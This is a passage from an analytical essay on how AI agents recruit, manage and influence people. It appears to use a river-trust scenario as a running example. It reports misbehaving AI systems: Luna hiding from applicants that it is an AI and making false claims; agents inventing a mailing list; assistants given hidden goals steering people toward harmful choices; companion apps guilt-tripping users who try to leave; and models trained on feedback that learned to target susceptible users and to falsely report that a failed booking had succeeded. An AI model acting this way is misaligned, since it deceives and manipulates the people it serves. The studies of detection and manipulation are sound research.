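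A driver who hates her job may hate the app, the pay or the lack of better options. Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* cites a 2025 Human Rights Watch report in which gig workers made an average of $5.12 an hour after expenses. Most people would be unhappy with that pay even under a kind human manager. Workers' dissatisfaction is a good reason to change the job, but it isn't evidence about the software unless we can hold pay and other job options constant.

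The table shows how far the main studies can do this.

| Study | What differed between groups | Does it separate the software from pay and alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and Benson | Whether workers saw a live count of their output | Yes, because pay stayed the same |
| Bai and colleagues | Whether a machine or a person handed out the work | Yes, because the rule for assigning work was also the same |
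| Schlund and Zitek | Whether software or a person did the monitoring | Yes, but mostly in short or imagined tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | How the employer monitored the job | Largely, because they measured how much more pay workers wanted |
| Chen and colleagues | Freedom to choose hours, estimated from a model | Partly |
| Rosenblat and Stark; Cameron | Nothing, since they observed people using existing apps | No |

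The studies that best isolate the software's effect don't suggest that it always harms motivation. A live count helped with simple work and hurt with complex work. Workers liked having a machine assign their tasks but disliked having one judge their ideas. However, none of the experiments gave the software power over someone's livelihood for months.

In real jobs, separating pay from algorithmic management is also somewhat artificial, because the software often sets the pay. The British drivers whom Binns and colleagues studied earned less after the pricing system changed, which seems to be a problem with algorithmic management as well as with wages. Still, a company could keep the same system for matching drivers and passengers and pay the drivers more.

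Workers' alternatives matter at least as much. Juliet Schor and colleagues interviewed 112 people who earned money through seven platforms for *Dependence and Precarity in the Platform Economy* (2020). People who used a platform to supplement another income were generally more satisfied than those who depended on it for basic expenses. Those with another income could turn down badly paid work and were less afraid of losing their account. The groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers didn't decide who had another income, but people on the same platform had the same software.

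For the same reason, Dana could treat a rating from the river agent as a game, while a low rating could make it hard for Joel to pay his rent. Redesigning the rating to measure useful work would help them both, but guaranteed shifts would help Joel more.

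## What AI agents have done as recruiters and managers

An AI agent called Luna hired the staff of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and sets their schedules. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, legally employs them and guarantees their pay, which is close to the guarantee that Joel needs. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then adding "For now."

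### Luna hires a staff

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop opened in April 2026. About two weeks later, Luna wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it had approved tinned seafood orders and employee schedule changes without asking a human first.

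Luna interviewed applicants over Google Meet. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and about half the applicants got offers. Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

This explanation is a good argument for telling applicants, because a fact likely to deter good applicants matters to their decision, and they need it before they turn down another job. Luna may have been right that a short listing is a bad place to explain an AI manager, but it could have explained this at the start of the interview. Some applicants may have guessed from the voice that Luna was an AI, but for the others, the offer was less open than the consent view requires.

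Luna also made false statements once the shop was running. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* repeats NBC News's findings that Luna told a reporter the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while struggling with a menu of countries. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry, counts the false statements and the surveillance of staff as direct harms. That label seems too strong for the false claim about tea. But people who work for Luna have to rely on what it tells them about their shifts, and they can't easily tell its mistakes from its decisions.

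Luna watches the staff through the shop's security cameras, and it wrote a rule about phones after seeing stills from the footage. This is the clearest example of control at the shop. A still can show that a worker is holding a phone but not why, and the worker may be replying to Luna, which contacts people by email, Slack and phone.

### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, and said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes the rule and the lab's prompts, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds Luna's first recommendation. Together with Stan's account, they give this sequence:

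1. Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook and took no contractual action.
3. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
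4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. The lab's staff told Luna that the worker had already received warnings, and prompted it further. Luna then recommended dismissal.
6. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The lab had the power at every important point, since it started the review, asked a leading question and approved the answer. Human review is a weaker safeguard when the reviewers have already pushed for the result. Luna had written in its April post that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own and not that of "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". It had also promised to work with a struggling employee before firing anyone. It kept that promise, but the people running the experiment pushed for the worker's dismissal.

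The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the lab's prompts, they show how models respond to a strong hint, but not whether a model would dismiss someone without one.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have fired this worker much sooner. That is plausible, but Luna was lenient partly because its memory was faulty, and workers can't rely on that. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. Self-determination theorists recommend clear expectations and consistent rules, and this worker had neither. Pettit would add that a worker whose boss overlooks their lateness still depends on the boss continuing to do so.

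The other staff don't seem to fear Luna. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one of them called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable. He was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money.

This remark comes from one part-time worker, and another stayed because they needed the job. He was also describing an agent that barely managed him, which self-determination theorists would probably see as abandoning him rather than supporting his autonomy. We can therefore infer little from his contentment about how people would feel under an agent that was good at getting more work out of them.

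The baristas at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm went further. Willison (2026) describes how Mona, the agent that runs the café, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. The staff eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strange purchases. Workers who mock their boss in front of customers probably don't much fear being punished for it. By Pettit's standard that is a good sign, though Swedish employment law and the human employer may be the reason. According to Petersson, the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

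Andon Labs has unusual reasons to be a patient employer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for its shop, Andon Market, except to market the startup. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. An ordinary shop in that position would cut wages or hours. We therefore can't learn from Andon Market how an AI manager treats staff when the owner needs the profit. Most of what we know about the dismissal also comes from Andon Labs, which wanted people to hear about it.

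The model behind Luna has also changed. NBC News reported in April that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model at the time of the dismissal, although Stan still names Sonnet 4.6. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows a screen in the shop displaying "Claude Fable 5.2". "Luna" is therefore a role that several models have filled, and staff who had learned how one model handled lateness might have to learn again with the next.

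### Copies of a human manager

Some managers are now experimenting with AI agents that, unlike Luna at Andon Market, imitate a particular person. These agents are trained on a manager's own messages and decisions, and can attend meetings or answer employees in that manager's style. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call them *manager clone agents* in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*. The researchers held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, who made up stories about workplaces where such agents were common and then discussed the stories.

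The participants thought a clone could stand in for a manager at meetings, pass information between levels of the organization, take over routine tasks and spread the manager's guidance more widely. But both managers and workers worried about who would be accountable and whether the clone would make them replaceable. They also expected less informal contact and more doubt about whether messages were authentic.

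That last worry complicates disclosure. Suppose Joel's supervisor at the river trust has an AI clone that writes to tell him his stretch of the bank looks excellent. A label saying that an AI wrote the message would be accurate, but Joel still wouldn't know whether his supervisor had seen the riverbank or even known about the praise. If she had done neither, he would learn little about his work from the message, and it would do nothing for his relationship with her. A more useful label would say what she had read and approved.

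Participants wanted clear limits on what the clones could do and a chance to build trust gradually. These requests are reasonable, but few participants had worked under the technology they were imagining. Managers and workers also attended every workshop together, so some workers may have held back. The study is useful for identifying problems to look for, but not for estimating how common they will be.

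### Tasks on RentAHuman

Luna's staff at least know who employs them. Workers on RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent posted a task, since the site allows both.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. An identifier in each listing showed how the requester had connected to the site. Ordinary web accounts had posted 204. Another 52 came through API keys, which let a program post directly, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. In total, 99 listings, about a third, came through channels built for software.

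The site also had a field for the type of requester. It was marked "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels, so it did not help workers find out who or what they were working for.

The 99 listings can't be used to count AI employers, because a person can also use an API key or approve every step an agent takes. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser, meanwhile, would look like a human. One account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted parts of a larger job, and another called "Clawdia" wanted an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a person behind even these accounts. Their sample also covers only one afternoon of listings, from a site that was a few weeks old.

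The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, so requesters had plenty of people to choose from. The median price was $25 per worker. One of the researchers applied for a small task, followed a public Instagram page as the listing required, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application and paid nothing. One attempt isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but workers who do a task before the requester accepts them risk not being paid.

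YeckehZaare studied what workers must do to prove they have finished a task. By 31 May, the site's labels had become more varied. Of 779 listings, 72 labelled the requester an agent or bot, 676 a human and 31 "other". The first study counted channels and the second counted labels, so we can't conclude that AI agents' share of the market had fallen from a third to a tenth.

In 31% of the 779 listings, workers were asked for something that identified them individually, and in 19% they were asked for work, evidence or availability on several separate occasions. The table compares the requests in the two main groups of listings.

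| What the listing asked for | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| A photograph as proof | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work, evidence or availability | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of a purchase or payment | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |

A single busy requester produced this difference, so it is not good evidence that AI agents supervise people more closely, although an agent might well ask for more photographs because it can't walk down to the riverbank and look. The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 displayed names. When YeckehZaare removed the name with the most agent-labelled listings, 36 were left, and three of those (8%) asked for repeated work or checks, compared with 17% of the human-labelled ones.

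The kind of task matters too. Research fieldwork made up 42% of the agent-labelled listings and 8% of the human-labelled ones, and fieldwork usually means going somewhere and recording what is there. The two groups were nearly equal on YeckehZaare's overall score for how much proof a listing demanded, with 58% of agent-labelled and 56% of human-labelled listings in the top two grades. YeckehZaare chose the most striking comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis to test in a new study.

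The stronger finding is an imbalance of power, which also exists when the requester is human. Many workers have to prove who they are to a requester whose own label comes from the requester or the platform and may be wrong. Publishing the required proof next to the price would help workers compare offers, but it wouldn't give them the information they need about whom to challenge when they think a rejection was unfair.

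Neither study collected workers' accounts of why they took these tasks or how they felt about them afterwards. More than half of YeckehZaare's listings were already cancelled, so many of the demands may never have reached anyone who did the work. The studies show what requesters asked for, but not whether workers endorse their reasons for doing the work or come away with any motive beyond the fee.

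### A story in the park

The agents in the AI Village had no money to pay anyone. In 2025 they set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest, o3, an OpenAI model, made up a budget for the event and later a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for the list. By the twentieth day, the human organisers had told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The organisers also supplied someone to film the event but left the agents to find someone to run it.

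Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the agents, asked for a volunteer on Twitter. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes answering the request. Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights, but wasn't certain that helping would benefit the agents. Schiavo volunteered mainly because it sounded interesting, but was also free that evening, quite liked public speaking, and hoped to set an example of people cooperating with AI systems in good faith.

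These are mostly the kinds of motive recommended in self-determination theory. Nobody paid or threatened Schiavo, and the agents' reply explained the task, the place and the time. Their notes were less straightforward. After 17 minutes without an answer, the agents listed Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an urgent follow-up.

Reading this filled Schiavo with dread, but it also appealed to a wish to be the one trustworthy person who could save the day. Schiavo calls it "hyper-targeted flattery" but says it was probably unintentional. The flattery can't explain Schiavo's earlier offer to help. It may have strengthened the commitment, since Schiavo sent three emails to agents that had gone offline for the day and decided to go to the park without waiting for them to confirm.

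On Klenk's account, the agents did not manipulate Schiavo if they wrote the phrase only as a note for their own planning, because they didn't choose it to influence anyone. Its effect was still much the same as if they had chosen it for that purpose. An agent that tracked which phrases got quick replies could soon start using this one on purpose.

Schiavo's account is the best evidence on endorsement from any of these cases, because Schiavo, a volunteer, thought about how the agents had been influential and wrote it down. Schiavo noticed the flattery and still seemed glad to have helped. After the event, Schiavo also felt drawn to using Claude more, because it had been the most helpful of the agents, but was uneasy about choosing an AI system on "vibes". Neither the agents nor the organisers had set out to change which product Schiavo used.

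The agents had almost no control over the people they recruited. Schiavo received the slides at 6:08 p.m. for a 7 p.m. start, and had to ask the agents to repair the plot when an audience vote led to a page that made no sense. Anyone could have gone home without losing anything. Everyone knew that AI agents had organised the event, and this was probably what attracted many of them. Luna expected the same fact to put applicants off. Both reactions may occur, since people have more to lose by working for a strange employer than by spending an evening in a park.

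AI Digest counted twenty-three attendees. Schiavo already knew most of them, including a boss and a fiancé, and others were interested in AI safety. One had flown in from Texas. So the event doesn't show that AI agents can recruit strangers, or people with no interest in AI. It was also a single evening, and the agents' novelty drew much of the turnout. Dana might go to the river once to see what an AI-organised clean-up is like, but by the fifth Saturday she would need a reason related to the river.

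## Does AI influence leave people better able to act on their own?

Suppose the river agent writes to Dana every week for ten weeks and then stops. If she never goes to the river again, the agent was supplying her motive. If she keeps going, she may have come to care about the work herself, but the agent may also have left her with a habit she would reject if she knew how she had acquired it.

In some experiments with conversational AI, researchers give the system a hidden goal and test whether it can steer people toward that goal. In others, people work with an AI system for a while, then researchers take it away and measure how well people manage without it.

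### Steering people toward a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to play someone with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had four possible solutions. One suited the person best, and the other three were harmful, such as a fitness tracker that was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually break the budget. Participants rated the solutions, discussed them for at least ten turns with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again.

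Some participants talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help them. Others got an assistant with secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options. A third group's assistant had the same secret goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Assistant | Money problems: switched to harmful | Money problems: switched to best | Emotional problems: switched to harmful | Emotional problems: switched to best |
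|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's opening summary gives 35.8% where the table has 28.3%, but the lower figure fits the effect size that the researchers report.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. If the same is true at the river, a hidden goal could be enough for the agent to sway Dana, even if the trust never tells it to use guilt.

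These choices had no consequences, though, and the products had no brand names, so participants had little reason to stick with their first choice. Even users of the neutral assistant switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the money decisions.

A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using choices that seemed real to them. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, it was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

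Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The petitions and investments were fictitious, but the participants didn't know that until the end.

On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did. After talking to the model, more people also agreed to sign a petition, and more put bonus money into their chosen investment. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned toward, and only the manipulative version was better than the cards at getting people to change sides.

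In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. Together with the GPT-4o experiment, this suggests that an AI system with a hidden goal can influence people without recognisable tricks.

Some of that influence may have been ordinary persuasion. These figures don't distinguish a participant who changed sides because of a good argument from one who gave in to fear. The secret goal is enough to make both cases suspect on the hidden-influence account, but if manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, we would need to know what convinced each person.

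The results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a developer who finds that an agent has little undue influence on British users can't assume the same is true elsewhere.

A model sometimes steers people even when nobody has given it a hidden goal. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive. The river agent might do the same when it passes on other volunteers' comments about the mud.

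### Who notices

Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative GPT-4o assistant found it helpful, depending on the assistant and the type of problem. In the money problems, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had tactics. In the emotional problems, no more than 10% did with either assistant. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

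The list of tactics therefore seems to have made the assistant easier to detect without making it more effective, at least when money was involved. A developer who wants influence to go unnoticed has good reason to leave out such a list.

Software might detect manipulation that people miss. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) generated conversations in which assistants, some of them malicious, advised simulated users on eight kinds of decision. They then used language models to detect manipulation by considering what the speakers intended. When the detector had to answer yes or no, it almost never flagged a harmless assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. When it instead gave a score from 0 to 10, with a low threshold of 2 for manipulation, it missed only 20%.

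Of 100 malicious assistants, the first method would catch 27 and the second 80. That is a large improvement for a small change, but the result comes from a hackathon project in which language models played every role. A low threshold also tends to produce more false alarms, which could be a nuisance for a trust whose agent sends hundreds of messages a week.

The malicious assistants were harder to detect when they could plan ahead. They then began by agreeing with the user and gradually introduced their own suggestion, whereas assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user openly, and the simulated users often refused. Detection worked best on financial decisions, perhaps because a false promise about an investment is easier to spot than a slanted remark about a friend.

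A detector that reads only messages would also struggle with Dana's case. A tactless but honest coordinator could have written the sentence about Ruth clearing the stretch alone. The sentence is suspicious because of how the agent chose it, and that information is in the agent's records, not in the message.

### When companions won't say goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six popular apps and end each chat by saying goodbye. They then classified the companions' replies.

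On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the user's departure. The figure was 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. A chatbot can therefore be warm without making it hard to leave. Differences in business model may explain some of the variation between apps.

The researchers then tested these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. Each person received a randomly chosen reply and could leave as soon as they had seen it.

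| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to abandon Jessie, who exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of Jessie grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
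| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. People who got the hint stayed because they were curious. Some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Others were just being polite. In 250 conversations where people kept writing, about 43% of them replied courteously, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. Guilt didn't explain the effect, and the replies didn't make people enjoy the conversation more.

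Guilt might still work on Dana. The participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes, whereas Dana has apologised to the trust before, and Ruth is a real person she may meet again. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but the experiment didn't test guilt or relationships that last for months.

In the last experiment, people read one of the replies and said how they would react. The plea and the arm-grabbing made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint, which had held people longest, did neither, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that removes a tactic only when customers complain would therefore probably keep the hint.

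The river agent could do something similar by telling Dana that it has news about her stretch of the bank and will share it on Saturday. She might even enjoy the suspense. But the agent could easily give her the news straight away and let her decide whether it is a reason to come.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The manipulative assistants in the first experiments had instructions to steer people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can also learn to manipulate from its training. They trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. This was a practical version of the problem where an agent can influence the values used to score it.

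In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users. A few were gullible or too dependent on it, and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else properly.

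This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, a random sample of 50 will contain one such conversation on average, and has about a 36% chance of containing none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The obvious remedies only partly worked. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool returned an error, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety training improved the therapist's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language but did little to change how it treated susceptible users.

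The study used simulated users and models that are small and old by now. The susceptible users were designed to reward bad advice, so the study shows what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that put their autonomy at risk. A model used to score answers during training also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though its own training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. So at least one condition for the manipulation learned in the simulation also exists outside it. That doesn't prove that any released model learned to manipulate in this way, and people may simply like being able to defer to someone.

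### Lost autonomy in real conversations

The same study also provides the best available evidence on how often ordinary chatbot use puts people's autonomy at risk. It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To avoid reading private messages, the researchers had another AI model rate the conversations for three risks: that the conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, and that the user would let it make or carry out personal decisions.

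Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

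In one recurring pattern, users asked what to write to a partner or relative, sent the chatbot's text word for word and came back for the next message. Some regretted it, and the researchers give "it wasn't me" as an example phrase. Users had generally asked for the scripts and verdicts themselves, and they seldom pushed back. Unlike in the experiments with hidden goals, the chatbot didn't need a goal of its own for these people to stop deciding for themselves.

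Sharma and colleagues could confirm actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many cases. But they looked only for losses of autonomy, so someone who used Claude to prepare for a difficult talk with a sister and then handled it well would not count as a gain. We can't tell from this study whether people's autonomy grows or shrinks overall.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common in conversations that users rated. The researchers don't know why. People may have come to trust chatbots with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

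### What people can do when the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how people perform once AI help is taken away. In the first experiment, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems and could get a correct answer by typing one word. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

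People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty and everyone received the same pay, so skipping reflected willingness to try as well as ability.

This comparison wasn't quite fair because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers chose whom to exclude before anyone got help. The difference shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this could have been chance.

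How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it.

| Group in the second experiment | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 77% | 7% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

All four groups had done about equally well on an easy test at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the beginning. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people again did worse and gave up more often once the assistant was gone.

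Liu and colleagues think that instant answers teach people to expect instant answers, but there are simpler explanations. The control group had just practised a dozen fraction problems, so it may have improved while the AI group did not. Some people in the AI group may also have been annoyed to lose a helpful tool, as Deci's students may have been when their pay stopped. In the second experiment, the control group lost a panel of worked solutions, but that was far less useful than an assistant that solved the problems.

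Whichever explanation is right, practicing with answers on demand prepared people less well than practicing without them. But the test came only minutes after the help stopped, so we don't know whether the difference would last a week.

Studies of students suggest that using AI can have longer-term effects on how well people work without it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A second version, designed to guide students like a tutor, prevented part of the harm. Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework also did worse afterwards. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a paper about AI in education, describes the same pattern among students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT, who did much better in practice but worse in exams.

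The paper argues that people learn from the effort that AI removes. It describes one study in which students with ChatGPT planned and checked their work less, and another in which adding questions to the AI's replies that made students think about their own learning restored some of this planning and checking. In a learning game, students with a moderate amount of choice learned more than those with very little or a great deal, so giving students more control does not always help.

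This affects how the river agent should carry out the handover. Suppose Dana asks who should clear which stretch next week. If the agent sends her a finished rota each time, the clean-ups will run smoothly but she will learn little. It could instead ask her who can't manage the steep part of the bank, let her draft the rota, and point out if she has put two newcomers together. That takes longer, and the first few Saturdays may go worse.

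### Coaching that ends with the app

Coaching someone to exercise, quit smoking or study is harder than tutoring them in maths, because they may know what to do and still not do it. Many apps address this with reminders, streaks, badges and leaderboards. Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that such apps regulate people from outside. People often abandon the apps within weeks, and the new behaviour tends to stop too, because nothing else was sustaining it.

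Alberts draws on self-determination theory but thinks designers have misapplied it. In an earlier review of 15 studies that applied the theory to behaviour change, Alberts and colleagues found that 11 tried to make the app itself more enjoyable. An enjoyable app may keep people running only as long as they like the app. Alberts would prefer one that helps them work out why running matters to them, teaches them to plan around bad weather and a busy week, and then gradually does less.

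On this view, falling use can be a sign of success. A language app might direct a learner to films, books and local groups, and she might then use the app less each month because she is using the language elsewhere. This is an awkward goal for a company that sells advertising. Alberts suggests subscriptions that include a "graduation" phase, though the company would still lose the customer when it ends.

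The argument is convincing about streaks, but it comes from a position paper that reports no trial, and when Charness and Gneezy paid students to go to the gym, the habit outlasted the payments. Perhaps the students had found a time that suited them, or discovered that they liked exercising. An external push can get someone past the unpleasant beginning, so that other motives have a chance to form.

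A trial of an AI coach can show whether people became better able to act on their own only if it keeps measuring them after the coaching stops. It should also include one group that gets simple weekly reminders and another that gets nothing. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether talking with the coach taught people anything that the reminders would not have.

### Whether lasting change is a good sign

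Suppose the trust runs such a trial with four groups of residents. The agent writes to three of the groups for ten Saturdays, then to no one for another ten. These results are invented.

| What the agent did | Average Saturdays attended while it was active | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Ran a leaderboard | 8 | 1 |
| Sent guilt messages | 6 | 5 |
| Prepared a handover | 6 | 5 |

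The leaderboard looks best while it is running, but once it stops, its volunteers come less often than people the agent never contacted. This suggests that the leaderboard crowded out some of the interest they already had. Without the second column, the trust would have wrongly picked the leaderboard.

But the guilt messages do just as well as the handover, although self-determination theorists would call guilt a controlled motive however long it lasts. False beliefs can last too. Sharma and colleagues looked at users who seemed to have adopted delusions that Claude had confirmed, and to have acted on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so persistence doesn't prove that an influence was cultivation.

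The trust could learn more by telling both groups how the agent had chosen its messages. If the guilt group's attendance then fell to two while the handover group's stayed at five, we would have good reason to think that only the handover had given people a motive they accepted. If both stayed at five, the result would be as hard to interpret as the experiment with the disclosed default, since we couldn't tell who accepted the guilt and who couldn't stop feeling it.

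Lasting dependence is not always a failure. Someone who wears glasses sees badly without them, but her optician hasn't manipulated her. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They think that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them.

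This distinction is sensible, but it leaves out who controls the tool. Whoever controls an AI agent can raise its price or make it steer people toward a sponsor's shop after they have come to rely on it, which can't happen with a pair of glasses. Dependence on an agent therefore calls for more caution than dependence on glasses, even when the lost skill seems unimportant.

How much the removal test matters therefore depends on what the help was for. A maths tutor has failed if the students can't do maths alone, and a handover has failed if it doesn't last after the agent withdraws. But if Dana has decided she wants to go to the river and asks the agent to remind her every Friday, she loses nothing important if she would forget without the reminder. She should be more worried if, after a year of messages, she can no longer say whether she wants to go.

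## Where laws and AI developers have drawn the line

Lawmakers have mostly banned AI influence that does serious damage, required AI systems to identify themselves, and given some workers a right to an explanation. No law requires the river trust to find out whether, after a year of messages, Dana still wants to go to the river. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules for their own models are stricter, but they don't have the force of law.

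### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Three elements matter here, and all must be present for the ban to apply.

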